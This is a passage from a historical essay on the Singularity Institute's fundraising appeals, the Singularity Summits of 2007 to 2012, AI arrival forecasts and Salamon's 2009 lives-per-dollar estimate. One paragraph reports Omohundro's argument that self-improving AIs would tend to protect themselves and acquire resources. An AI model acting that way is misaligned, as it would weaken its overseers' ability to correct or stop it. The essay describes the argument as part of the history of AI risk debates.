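Supporters recalled conflicting totals, under $200,000 and about $270,000, and the tax filings help a little to decide between them. Reinhart's figures in *SIAI* show that Thiel gave $125,000 in 2007, or 62.5% of his $200,000 pledge. If he paid in proportion to what other donors gave, the challenge raised about 62.5% of $400,000, or $250,000, which is much closer to the higher recollection. Thiel's $125,000 also suggests that donors missed the 45-day target, because meeting it would have required him to pay at least $150,000, half of his pledge plus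 the bonus.

This is an inference, since the filings record gifts by donor and year, not by drive. Thiel may have paid part of his pledge in 2008, or given some of the $125,000 for another purpose. It is also unclear whether the $400,000 was the matching money alone or the total including the match. The headline figure for the 2006 drive had included the match. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, which copies a Wikipedia article, attributes half the matching funds to Thiel, which would mean that other large donors put up the rest.

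The challenge almost certainly fell short of its goal, but that does not show that donors had rejected the message. If it raised $250,000, it still raised more than the 2006 drive.

### The window of opportunity

In his release for the second Summit, dated 13 August 2007, Emerson gave another reason for haste, saying that "we are in a crucial window of opportunity", with "temporary but powerful leverage to influence the outcome". He added: "Only a small group of scientists are aware of the central issues." The Summit's website also described "a window of opportunity to shape how we develop advanced artificial intelligence", according to text Modha (2007) copied from it in *The Singularity Summit 2007*.

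Leverage here means how much a given amount of effort changes the outcome. A window of leverage has to open and to close. It opens when people know enough about the problem to do useful work on it. In 1900 nobody could have made AI safer, however much money they had. It closes when something makes the same effort count for less, and there are at least three ways this could happen:

- Smarter-than-human AI arrives, and people can no longer change its goals.
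- Many more people start working on the problem, so each additional person or dollar adds less.
- AI developers settle on designs, habits and rules that become costly to change.

Only the first depends directly on when smarter-than-human AI arrives. The second fits Emerson's remark about the small group of scientists. It would be good news, because early donors would lose their advantage only once others had taken up the work. Emerson was trying to bring this about, since he said he had created the Summit to "expand discussion". The third could happen decades before anyone builds such an AI, so a donor's leverage can be temporary even if nobody knows when that AI will arrive.

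A donor deciding whether to give this year or later still needs some idea of how soon it will be too late to give. Suppose that leverage stays constant until AI arrives and then falls to zero, and that the donor can invest money at 5% a year. Waiting one year multiplies the gift by 1.05 and the chance that it comes in time by 1 − h, where h is the probability that AI arrives during that year.

| AI equally likely to arrive in any of the next | h | Effect of $1 given a year later, compared with $1 given now |
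|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 0.95 |
| 20 years | 5% | 1.00 |
| 50 years | 2% | 1.03 |

The donor should give now in the first case and wait in the third, while in the second the timing makes almost no difference. "The coming decades" could mean 20 years or 50, so the phrase does not settle the question. Crowding and fixed habits would both be reasons not to wait, but Emerson did not estimate either. His argument was a good reason to think early work was valuable, but to show that 2007 was a crucial year, he would have needed at least a rough range of dates.

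Yudkowsky made a similar case in a five-minute talk he wrote that year for a small conference. He said that technologies to improve on human intelligence would come "in the next few decades", that "almost no one is paying serious attention", and that "the marginal impact of additional efforts could be huge". This argument too relies mostly on neglect, and its "could" is more cautious than Emerson's wording.

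Thiel sounded quite different from Emerson in the same release. He said that people had long predicted AI was "right around the corner", and that it was taking longer than many had expected, "with many disappointments along the way". He nevertheless thought that anyone who saw nothing important happening was "living in a fantasy". These views are consistent, because a record of failed near dates is a reason to distrust the next near date but is much weaker evidence about whether AI will ever come. The record is a problem for the window argument, though, because anyone who had announced a closing window during an earlier wave of optimism would have been badly wrong about how long it would stay open. In its notice for the event, *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), Mediamatic said that people had been making similar claims for 50 years and asked "What is different now?", a question that Emerson's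 release did not answer.

Thiel's case for AI did not depend on a timeline. In his talk at the Summit, he told investors to look for something "fundamentally true" that nobody else had seen, and said AI was so out of fashion that it was perhaps the only theme that made sense for venture capital. He also thought that extremely good and extremely bad futures were both more likely than people supposed. He argued that investors can bet only on the good ones, because after a catastrophe there would be nothing left to buy. Funding a charity that works on safety is one of the few ways to spend money on preventing the bad ones, although Thiel did not draw that conclusion in this part of his talk.

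### Yudkowsky's three schools

The second Summit took place at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco on 8 and 9 September 2007. About 600 people attended, by the count of Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, his report for the magazine *Reason*. Yudkowsky gave an early talk on what people meant by "Singularity". In an essay from the same month, Yudkowsky (2007) set out three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim:

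| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past suggests | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when AI will arrive |
| Event horizon (the novelist Vernor Vinge) | Minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about what follows |
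| Intelligence explosion (the statistician I. J. Good, and Yudkowsky himself) | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop | The loop runs away, and soon produces minds far beyond human ones |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict. His example was someone who makes predictions for 2099 by extending Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. On the event-horizon view, this person is trying to predict what a mind smarter than their own will do. On the intelligence-explosion view, Moore's Law would stop holding because the designers of new computers would think at the speed of transistors.

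Yudkowsky compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement in intelligence leads on average to k more of about the same size. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to ten in total, counting the first, and then the process dies out. If k is above 1, the improvements keep multiplying until they reach some physical limit. Because k determines how the process unfolds but not when it begins, a donor could accept Yudkowsky's reason for concern and still reject all of Kurzweil's dates.

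The distinction protected the Institute if Kurzweil's forecasts failed, but the staff were still telling donors that AI would likely come in the coming decades. If they did not rely on Kurzweil's curves, they needed other grounds for that prediction, and Yudkowsky's essay offered none. The core claim about acceleration suggests that AI may come sooner than people expect, but gives no idea of the year.

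Listeners took different things from the talk. In *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, Corwin (2007) found the accelerating-change school mostly absurd and the intelligence explosion the most compelling of the three schools, and she saw nothing wrong with "at least a few people" studying it. Bailey explained the three schools accurately, but he opened his report with the dates 2030 and 2050 and ended by telling readers to get ready for "a really fast ride". He also urged them to support the Institute, so he, at least, still connected Kurzweil's dates with Yudkowsky's cause.

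### Dates and doubts on the 2007 stage

Several speakers at the second Summit said when they expected AI or how likely they thought it was. Hughes (2007) included an estimate in the abstract of *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, and *The Panasonic Professor* (goatchurch, 2007) quoted the opening speaker, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| Speaker | Claim |
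|---|---|
| Peter Voss | "Almost certainly" in less than 10 years, "quite likely" in less than five |
| Ben Goertzel | A positive Singularity in nine years, with enough effort |
| Ray Kurzweil | Before 2030 |
| James Hughes | "Very likely" within 50 years |
| Rodney Brooks | "When", not "if", with no year |

The dates range from before 2012 to 2057. The two earliest came from people who ran companies trying to build general AI. One of them, Goertzel, was also the Institute's director of research at the time.

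Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned whether progress was accelerating. He noted that world economic output had grown at a fairly steady rate over the past century, and that average life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil replied that his projections were mainly about information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in quality. For example, an Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977, while a far more capable iMac now cost $1,149. Kurzweil defended the curve for computing power, but he didn't show that cheaper computing will produce general intelligence by a particular year, as a forecast of AI must. Norvig also gave an example of a forecast that was much too slow. In a 1986 novel, Arthur C. Clarke imagined a library 1,500 years in the future, which Google had outgrown within about 20 years.

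Hughes said he had probably started to expect general AI when he was twelve, had no calculations to support it, and suspected that many in the room believed it "for not entirely rational reasons". He warned against admitting that disaster is possible but pressing ahead as if a good ending were assured, a bias he associated with millennial religious movements. He did not think concern about the future was itself irrational. He considered it sensible to worry about nuclear war and work on arms control, but not to be certain that war will come. He called the Institute's Friendly AI work a good project, but he also wanted people to work on computer security and international agreements.

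Brooks called his talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". He was sceptical of both the promises and the worries, and complained of too much "techno salvation and techno holocaust", but he did not reject exponential growth. Lamis (2007), in *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, reported that Brooks compared a robot cart that took six hours to cover 20 metres in 1978 with Stanley, which finished its desert race in about the same time, and concluded that the distance robots could drive by themselves had doubled every two years. The figures support this, since the race was about 212 kilometres long, which gives roughly 13 doublings in 27 years. Brooks offered no date for general AI, and according to Corwin he suggested that people might not be clever enough to build it.

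His main argument was that people can't prepare well for problems they can't foresee. He asked the audience to imagine Parisians watching the first hot air balloon in 1783. They might have worried that it would set fire to the city, but they could not have foreseen aircraft noise. Likewise, he said, general AI will arrive in a world that has already changed, and many people may by then have brain implants. If he was right, people in 2007 could have been working on the wrong problems, so the Institute's window might not have opened yet. A slow transition would also give people more chances to correct their mistakes, so leverage would last longer than Emerson implied.

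The Institute's side could partly answer that some dangers may follow from very general features of intelligent machines, whatever the world around them looks like. Yudkowsky was working on how a machine could keep its goals stable while rewriting itself. At the same Summit, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving AIs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Researchers can study such problems early if the arguments hold for almost any design. Brooks's example is weaker against this sort of theory than against detailed plans for a future society.

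Brooks did think one question was urgent, whether military robots should be able to choose their own targets. He said that "now is the time to act" on it and proposed adding rules to the Geneva Conventions. Armed robots were already in use, though a person controlled the weapon.

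## Dates named at the Summits of 2008 to 2012 and the Institute's own estimates

In a press release for the 2008 Summit in San Jose, the Institute's staff wrote that Justin Rattner, chief technology officer of the chipmaker Intel, thought the gap between humans and machines would close by 2050. Fox (2008) forwarded the release to a mailing list as *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*. Rattner had discussed this at an Intel event in August. His own words were more cautious, since he spoke of a future, 40 years ahead, in which "many people think" machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence. Wood (2008), who attended the Summit, reported in *The Singularity will go mainstream* that Rattner talked there about keeping Moore's Law going until at least 2020.

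The staff also quoted Kurzweil in the release as saying that every Summit improved on the one before "as we get closer to the Singularity". Anyone who expects a Singularity could say this, whether they expect it in 2045 or 2345, but readers who knew Kurzweil's dates could work out how many years he thought remained. The host of the 2009 Summit ended the first day with a similar remark, which The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine about technology and society, covered under the headline "One day closer to the Singularity".

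Kurzweil has repeatedly given two dates, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) summarises. He says that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have made themselves a billion times more intelligent by merging with their machines. He calls only the second event the Singularity. He bases both dates on a "law of accelerating returns", by which technology improves exponentially. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) describe an earlier version of his method, which treats biological evolution, technology and computing as parts of the same trend and uses Moore's Law as a key input. Armstrong and Sotala considered his expertise the main evidence that the trend holds.

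### Other dates and doubts

Vernor Vinge told an interviewer on stage in 2008 that he still expected the Singularity by 2030, "barring major human disasters". He also said that "classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed" and advised people to plan for several scenarios instead. His date was close to Kurzweil's first one, although he rejected the kind of evidence Kurzweil used.

Dharmendra Modha, who ran IBM's cognitive computing laboratory, gave the nearest date. He said his team had simulated a rat's brain at a tenth of its natural speed and should be able to simulate a human brain at full speed by 2018. A human brain has roughly 400 times as many neurons as a rat's, so the goal required about 4,000 times as much computing, or twelve doublings in ten years. Moore's Law would account for about five, and the rest would have to come from larger machines and better methods. Even a full-speed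 simulation would not think like a person if the model left out an important part of how neurons work.

John Horgan was the main sceptic that year. He listed fields where progress had been flat, among them nuclear fusion, gene therapy and the treatment of mental illness, and accused believers of using rhetoric better suited to religion than to science. Kurzweil gave much the same reply he had given Peter Norvig in 2007. He said his claim was about information technologies, but added that medicine was becoming one.

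Pete Estep, who led a foundation for improving human memory, called himself an agnostic. He said he could not judge whether a singularity within 20 years was feasible, but that the possibility of a near one already changed how people should plan. His position was closer to the Institute's later view than Kurzweil's was.

Several later speakers gave their clearest estimates in writing. *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, includes estimates from Shane Legg, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter and the philosopher David Chalmers.

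| Speaker and Summit | Estimate | Where given |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, all seven | Human-level AI by 2029, Singularity by 2045 | Books and talks |
| Vernor Vinge, 2008 | Singularity by 2030, barring disasters | On stage |
| Justin Rattner, 2008 | Gap between humans and machines closes by 2050 | Intel event, as the Institute reported it |
| Marcus Hutter, 2009 | Not much later than the 2030s | Paper, 2012 |
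| David Chalmers, 2009 | Human-level AI more likely than not this century | Paper, 2010 |
| Shane Legg, 2010 | 2028 as the expected year | Article, 2009 |
| Stuart Armstrong, 2012 | 80% chance that it takes between 5 and 100 years | On stage |

The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* reports a sell-out crowd of 500 that year, and the audience grew to more than 800 in 2009. The programme also widened, which made dates for AI less prominent. In 2011 the economist Tyler Cowen spoke on "The Great Stagnation", his thesis that innovation has slowed since the 1970s, and debated Michael Vassar. At the same Summit a Russian entrepreneur presented a project called "Immortality 2045", which had Kurzweil's year in its name. Of the 17 items MIRI lists for 2012, only five have titles that mention AI, the Singularity or the making of minds. Others include talks on viruses, personal genomics and the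 history of violence. A visitor could enjoy the Summit without accepting any timeline, and might leave without learning why the Institute considered AI urgent.

### The Uncertain Future

While Kurzweil was giving single years, the Institute's staff were building The Uncertain Future, a web application that discouraged people from doing so. They developed most of it in the summer of 2008 and announced its release in December 2009. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) complained that Kurzweil gave a specific range of predictions, including dates for AI, without attaching probabilities to them.

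The application broke the question of when AI will arrive into parts. Users estimated how long Moore's Law would continue, how much computing it takes to model the brain, and how likely a nuclear war or other great disruption was. For each, they drew a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely they thought each possible value was, and could consult experts' opinions beside it. The application then combined the curves into a distribution over possible futures.

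Combining the probabilities of separate events tends to make people less sure of their favourite scenario. If a forecast depends on five independent events, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. Rayhawk and colleagues found that for many users the "mainline" scenario had less than half of the total probability.

The tool's answer depended on the user's beliefs, so it did not give the Institute a date of its own. It also shared a weakness with the forecasts it was meant to improve on, because two of its inputs concerned hardware, and faster computers lead to AI only if someone knows how to program them. Even users who were honest about their uncertainty over each input could get a misleading answer if the model connecting the inputs was wrong.

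### What the staff estimated

Despite this work, the staff sometimes gave single years without probabilities. In 2011, Luke Muehlhauser wrote questions and answers for the website, which survive as MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. In it, Yudkowsky "expects the intelligence explosion by 2060". Rattner's date is 2048, which may simply be 40 years added to 2008.

The FAQ also reports that Rodney Brooks and Douglas Hofstadter thought an intelligence explosion might happen, but probably not in the 21st century. Four years earlier, Tyler Emerson had quoted Hofstadter in a press release as calling the Singularity a "rapidly approaching cloud". The FAQ therefore gives a fairer account of Hofstadter's opinion than the release did.

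The FAQ is misleading where Muehlhauser wrote that Michael Nielsen, a quantum computing expert who spoke in 2009, put the probability of an intelligence explosion by 2100 between 0.2% and about 70%. *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity* is about the range of views a reasonable person could hold. Nielsen multiplied the probability of human-level AI within 100 years by the probabilities of the later steps. With three steps, a chance of about 13% at each gives 0.2% and a chance of about 89% at each gives 70%, so moderate disagreements at each step can produce an enormous disagreement about the result.

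Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, an Institute researcher who had spoken at the 2009 Summit on the value of work on AI risk, gave a more careful estimate in their 2012 book chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They argued for a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. They thought it a mistake to be 90% confident either that AI would arrive this century or that it would not, which implies a probability between 10% and 90%. They reasoned that nobody knows what it takes to build a digital intelligence, so nobody knows what groundwork is missing or how long it will take. In 2000 the Institute's staff had considered 2008 or 2010 the most probable dates for their own machine.

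Surveys gave the staff little reason to be more precise. AI Impacts reports that in a 2006 poll at AI@50, a conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of respondents said AI would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it never would. Participants at a 2011 conference in Oxford gave median estimates of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI and 2150 for a 90% chance.

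### Armstrong and Sotala's study of past forecasts

At the 2012 Summit, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that nobody was good at predicting when AI would arrive. He had written the underlying paper with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute. Two of the Institute's researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of them about when it would arrive.

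Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI. If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if the forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "during this century", and he published the data so that others could make their own estimates. He and Sotala then compared the forecasts in several ways:

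- Forecasts often differed by 50 years or more, and the experts did not agree on any period.
- Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away. So did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%).
- Fifteen forecasts had already failed, and their time horizons looked much like the others.
- Only 12 of 55 forecasters (22%) expected AI within five years of their own likely death. This was evidence against the popular theory that people predict AI just in time to save themselves.

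A forecast of 20 years is suspicious only because people kept making it as the decades passed. AI can't have been 20 years away in 1965, in 1985 and again in 2005. Armstrong and Sotala noted the common explanation that such a date is close enough to make the work seem relevant but far enough away that the forecaster will not be proved wrong during their career. Kurzweil's 2029 fell inside the band at both the 2008 and 2012 Summits, but he had kept the same year, so he at least had not postponed AI.

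Armstrong explains the poor record by distinguishing two kinds of work. "Grind" is work that gets done if enough people keep at it, such as making a film, and past projects show roughly how long it takes. "Insight" is a new idea, which nobody can schedule. Many forecasters predict when computers will match the brain in some measure of power, which is grind, and conclude that AI will exist by then, without accounting for the insight it also needs. Forecasters also get almost no feedback, because human-level AI has never arrived, and people rarely become good at a task without feedback.

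Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The percentages for the two groups therefore don't show that expertise is useless. The wide spread of the dates does not depend on that comparison. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts later judged such forecasts less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative". It also found a probable bias towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic forecasts are more likely to get published.

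### Why the Institute publicised it

Armstrong told the audience that AI forecasts are poor, but this did not necessarily undercut the Institute's urgent appeals for money, because he wanted people to be less certain in both directions. When a listener asked whether he meant that AI would come later than people thought, he answered that a crucial insight "might arrive tomorrow". The audience laughed when he gave his own 80% range, which was 5 to 100 years.

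Such a range still supports preparing early. If the 80% is spread evenly across the range and the remaining 20% is split equally between earlier and later dates, the chance of AI within 20 years is about 23%. If a theory of safe AI takes 20 years to develop, even work begun at once has almost a one-in-four chance of finishing too late. Someone certain that AI would arrive in 2060 could put off the work for decades without expecting to be late, but the evidence against confident forecasts also counts against that certainty.

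The same calculation gives about a 31% chance of AI within 30 years, and the chance reaches 50% only after about 52 years. In the 2007 appeal, the Institute's staff had said that humanity would "likely" create a powerful AI "in the coming decades". On these assumptions, that is true only if "the coming decades" means half a century or more. Armstrong may have put more weight on the earlier years, but he also warned listeners against trusting anyone's opinion on the matter, including their own.

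The study also distanced the Institute's staff from people whose predicted dates might soon prove wrong, and academics were more likely to respect an organisation that checked its own field's record. Armstrong used it to change the subject from when AI will come to what it will be like. He defended a modest version of Stephen Omohundro and Yudkowsky's argument that many designs for general AI could behave dangerously in unexpected ways. From this he concluded that programmers should have to convince moderate sceptics that a design is safe before going ahead, which makes sense regardless of when AI arrives.

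Yudkowsky still expressed urgency but did not name a year. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan, he imagined having the power to restrict AI research by law and said that even then people would be working to "an unknown deadline".

### Kurzweil's dates and the Institute's reputation

Reporters tended to explain the Institute's event through Kurzweil. In *Machine Intelligence*, her Forbes report on the 2009 Summit, Myers (2009) called him the Singularity's "main man" and wrote that he expected machines to surpass human intelligence by 2029, although he gave that date for machines matching it. She mentioned that others expected a wait of 40 to 100 years. She then quoted Vassar's warning that people after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish". The quotation included no date, but a reader could easily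 connect it with 2029.

Myers also interviewed Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended. Rabkin said that researchers were "nowhere close" to human-comparable AI and that no colleague had ever mentioned the Singularity. This was only one student's account, but the Institute needed people like Rabkin's colleagues to take its research seriously. Scienceline's *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone* likewise used Kurzweil's charts to explain the Singularity, but noted that only some of the speakers seemed "purely Kurzweilian".

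The Institute's staff were partly responsible for this. McCabe (2009) circulated their release for the 2009 Summit, titled *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009 in New York*. The staff described the conference as devoted to "increasing intelligence and accelerating change". Yudkowsky had used "accelerating change" in 2007 as the name for Kurzweil's school. The New Atlantis reported that the host introduced Kurzweil as the reason everyone was there. MIRI lists recordings of Kurzweil for all seven Summits, but none of Yudkowsky for 2008 or 2012.

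Kurzweil's fame also brought in money. The Lifeboat Foundation, another group concerned with existential risk, carried a notice for the 2010 Summit in which the Institute's staff told buyers that tickets were tax-deductible donations and that almost all of the money would support the Institute's research and academic work. People who paid to hear Kurzweil's dates were therefore funding people who did not accept his method for estimating them.

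Supporters had noticed this advantage years before the first Summit. *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a June 2002 message to the SL4 mailing list, argued that Kurzweil was promoting a "safe, sanitized" idea that only superficially resembled the original. But it said he was probably a net benefit, because people interested in his version might search for the word "Singularity" and find the Singularity Institute.

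The disadvantage was that attacks on Kurzweil could seem to refute the Institute, especially to donors who thought there was only one theory of the Singularity. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued in "The Singularity Isn't Near" that Kurzweil was wrong about how fast brain science and AI were progressing and that there would be no singularity by 2045. Allen could be entirely right without contradicting Muehlhauser and Salamon, whose estimate covered the whole century.

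The staff usually answered by separating the ideas, as Yudkowsky had done with his three schools, but they were not always consistent. When Muehlhauser announced the FAQ on Less Wrong as *Singularity FAQ*, a commenter objected that he had listed different events as if they were one, since Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 had little in common with what Yudkowsky expected by 2060. Muehlhauser agreed and changed the text to say what each person was predicting. The staff later replaced "Singularity" in the title with "Intelligence Explosion".

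Yudkowsky was still explaining in 2016 how his view differed from Kurzweil's. In answers copied in *Yudkowsky disagreement with Kurzweil* (pinouchon, 2016), he said that Moore's Law can't be used to predict when AI will arrive because "AI is a software problem". He also doubted that the first superhuman intelligences would come from people merging with machines, which Kurzweil dates to 2045.

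## The 2009 estimate of eight lives saved per dollar

Anna Salamon gave the opening and closing talks at the 2009 Summit, held in New York on 3 and 4 October. The programme in Orban (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, lists the closing talk as "How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation". In it she estimated that people could save about eight lives per dollar by working on AI risk or paying others to do so. Yudkowsky had told supporters in 2000 to compare actions by their expected value, but admitted that he had never done the arithmetic, some of which Salamon did in this talk.

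### The inputs and the sum

According to a sceptical blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), Salamon spent much of the talk explaining why people should write down rough estimates. She said people tend to act from habit or to fit a role, and gave the example of students who spend four years in medical school without first comparing salaries. She then turned to AI. A listener recorded her probabilities in a Less Wrong post, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, and the blogger recorded her estimate of eight lives saved per dollar.

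| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Humanity builds AI before something else destroys it | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills everyone | 80% |
| People manage to build safeguards | 40% |
| Current work makes the difference | 30% |
| Lives at stake | About 7 billion |
| Total cost of the current work | Not recorded; about $61 million by inference |

The product of the four probabilities, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3, is about 7.7%, which both the listener and the blogger gave as 7%. This is the chance that current work prevents a disaster, though the blogger guessed that it was the chance of the world ending. The chance of a disaster if nobody builds safeguards is 80% of 80%, or 64%.

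A 7% chance of saving 7 billion people is worth 490 million lives on average. Salamon divided the benefit by the effort. According to a transcript that a commenter later quoted under a fundraising appeal from the Singularity Institute (2011), she said that each half day of time came to something like 800 lives, and added, "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." The commenter said that her slide emphasised this point.

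The listener did not write down the total effort, but the lives-saved rates imply it. At eight lives per dollar, saving 490 million lives would cost about $61 million. At 800 lives per half day of work, it would take about 610,000 half days, or roughly 1,200 years of full-time work. Together, the rates imply a cost of $100 per half day, or about $50,000 a year for one researcher. The totals would be about 10% higher if Salamon used 7.7% instead of 7%.

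The estimate looks less startling as a probability. About 6.8 billion people were alive in 2009, so saving an average of eight lives per dollar means that each dollar has about a one in 850 million chance of averting human extinction. At that rate, $500,000, a little less than the Institute's budget at the time, would buy a chance of about one in 1,700.

If Salamon did divide a total benefit by a total cost, her figure is an average, but a donor needs to know the effect of the next dollar. That effect may be smaller than the average if the best projects already have money, or larger if the donation brings in new researchers.

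### Where a date would enter

None of Salamon's inputs is a date. Her 80% chance of AI covers any time before humanity dies of something else, so AI in 2020 and AI in 2200 count equally. In her opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon had said that nobody knew the year and that she was not relying on Moore's Law. She still told the audience that the time to think about the problem was now, because once intelligent machines began building better ones, the world would change faster than people could think. This is a reason to prepare before that process starts, but not specifically in 2009.

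The date of AI's arrival mostly affects the 30% chance that current work makes the difference. If AI is far off, later researchers will have time to do the same work, so an early dollar changes less. The table shows how much less under a simple model, which is not Salamon's own. The model assumes that every year of research counts equally, that current work amounts to about 1,200 years, and that later researchers continue it until AI arrives. It replaces her 30% with current work's share of the total and keeps her other inputs the same.

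| Years of later research before AI arrives | Lives per dollar with 100 later researchers | Lives per dollar with 1,000 later researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

In this model, Salamon's 30% corresponds to about 100 later researchers working for 29 years. The estimate depends as much on the size of the future field as on the date, since ten times as many researchers would change it as much as ten times as many years.

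The model probably overestimates the benefit if AI comes soon, because it keeps the chance of building safeguards at 40% even though people would have less time to build them. Even the current work would take a hundred people twelve years. On the other hand, the model may underestimate the value of early work, which can attract later researchers and give them something to build on.

Even the lowest figure in the table amounts to about $2.80 per life. In 2009 GiveWell estimated that VillageReach, a health charity, would save lives for under $1,000 each. By Salamon's method, donations to reduce AI risk would therefore save several hundred times as many lives per dollar even if AI were a century away, so a donor who trusted the method hardly needed to know when AI would arrive. Salamon said in the talk that the result might be ten times lower if AI improved gradually instead of suddenly, but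 that the bargain still seemed "robust".

### Whose dollars the number described

In September 2013 the blogger Alexander Kruel, a frequent critic of the Institute, attributed this line to Salamon: "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". She could not have used those words in 2009, because the Institute had not yet changed its name. Her defenders on Less Wrong said that she had been estimating the value of a good outcome from AI, and that the Institute was only one of several groups working towards that outcome. Her critics answered that the number was on her slide and that she had clearly meant it.

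The $61 million sum was nearly a century of income for the Institute at its 2009 level, which supports the defenders: Salamon was almost certainly thinking of a whole field of research. But the audience had good reason to connect the figure with the Institute. According to The New Atlantis, she ended by saying that people should fund AI research and the Singularity Institute. The listener who noted her inputs also understood the 7% as the chance that the Institute's current work would save the world. An Institute staff member later wrote that he could not remember whether she had meant the field or the Institute.

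Salamon did give the Institute's own rate, in writing, within about two months of the Summit. A Less Wrong reader had asked why he should give $1,000 to the Institute rather than to the SENS Foundation, which works on ageing. She replied that the Institute reduced existential risk at a rate she "might very crudely ballpark at 8 expected current lives saved per dollar donated", not counting future generations. Salamon almost certainly wrote this. The commenter listed herself among the co-authors of the paper on The Uncertain Future and gave an Institute email address containing Salamon's first name, and readers thanked her as Anna.

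Kruel's line misquoted the talk, as the defenders said, but it was close to what she had told a prospective donor about the Institute.

In the comment, Salamon also addressed the effect of an extra $1,000, which could not be worked out from the talk's total. She said it would buy nearly a month of work from someone like the participants in the Institute's 2009 summer programme, which had cost about $30,000 and brought in 15 people for various periods over three months. She wrote that the Institute was "strongly money-limited" and had a backlog of papers and other projects waiting for skilled people. A little over a year later, its staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding.

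Her prices do not quite match the talk. If $1,000 buys about a month, a half day costs around $24, and at eight lives per dollar it saves about 190 lives, not 800. The difference may mean that assistants achieve less than experienced researchers, or that Salamon carried the number over from the talk without recalculating it for the Institute. She told the reader to try a similar estimate for SENS, and named Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as another group worth considering.

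Luke Muehlhauser, by then MIRI's executive director, complained in 2013 that Kruel had left out Salamon's warning not to trust the calculation too much. He pointed out that other charity experts had published figures that proved far too optimistic, such as the philosopher Peter Singer's $200 per life. But he disagreed with Salamon's statement that the bargain seemed robust, and she agreed with him. The issue now looked more complicated to her than in 2009, and her estimate of what a donation could do was "lower (though still high)", though she did not give a new number.

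### The argument among donors

In the summer of 2011, the estimate came up in comments on the Singularity Institute's appeal, which offered to match gifts up to $125,000. Peter Wildeford called eight lives per dollar "an awful, awful lot" and wrote that he would give to the Institute if the claim was true. Another commenter thought any rough calculation with such a result was "probably wrong".

A third commenter restated the number as a chance of one in a billion per dollar, or about one in 2,000 for doubling the Institute's budget for a year. He said this did not sound "obviously crazy", but it was a higher chance than he would grant an organisation merely for saying it reduced extinction risk. Someone else replied that the figure matched his own estimates, and that no credible method could give a result at least ten times lower.

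The restatement answers the complaint that the number is impossibly large. Because extinction would kill everyone, even a very small change in its probability is worth many lives. But the restatement is no evidence that the Institute's chance was one in 2,000 rather than one in two million. Whether the number seems absurd or modest depends on the unit, and is a poor guide to how well the Institute would use the money.

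In another exchange on Less Wrong, a sceptic argued that someone who acts on every sketchy argument with an extreme conclusion will usually be acting on a mistake, so there has to be some reason to think that this argument is different. He guessed that research could lower the total risk of extinction by only about 1%, even with unlimited funding, and he doubted that people can estimate such small probabilities at all. His opponents answered that anyone who refuses every uncertain action with huge stakes is guaranteed to do no good. They also wanted him to spell out his reasons for suspicion and see how strongly they applied to this case.

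The sceptic's 1% is only seven times lower than Salamon's 7%. If it also cost $61 million, the return would still be about one life per dollar, though unlimited funding could cost far more. To bring her result down to one life per $1,000 by changing only the probabilities, he would have had to make their product 8,000 times smaller, for example by dividing each of the four by about nine and a half. Few people could be confident that their own guesses about AI were accurate to within that factor. The dispute was therefore more about whether to act on the product of several guesses than about her inputs.

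### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

In August 2011, before the drive closed, Holden Karnofsky expressed this distrust mathematically in a GiveWell blog post titled "Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)". Among other arguments, he criticized the claim that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best because any imaginable chance of success, multiplied by so many lives, gives an enormous number. He critiqued the Institute itself the following year.

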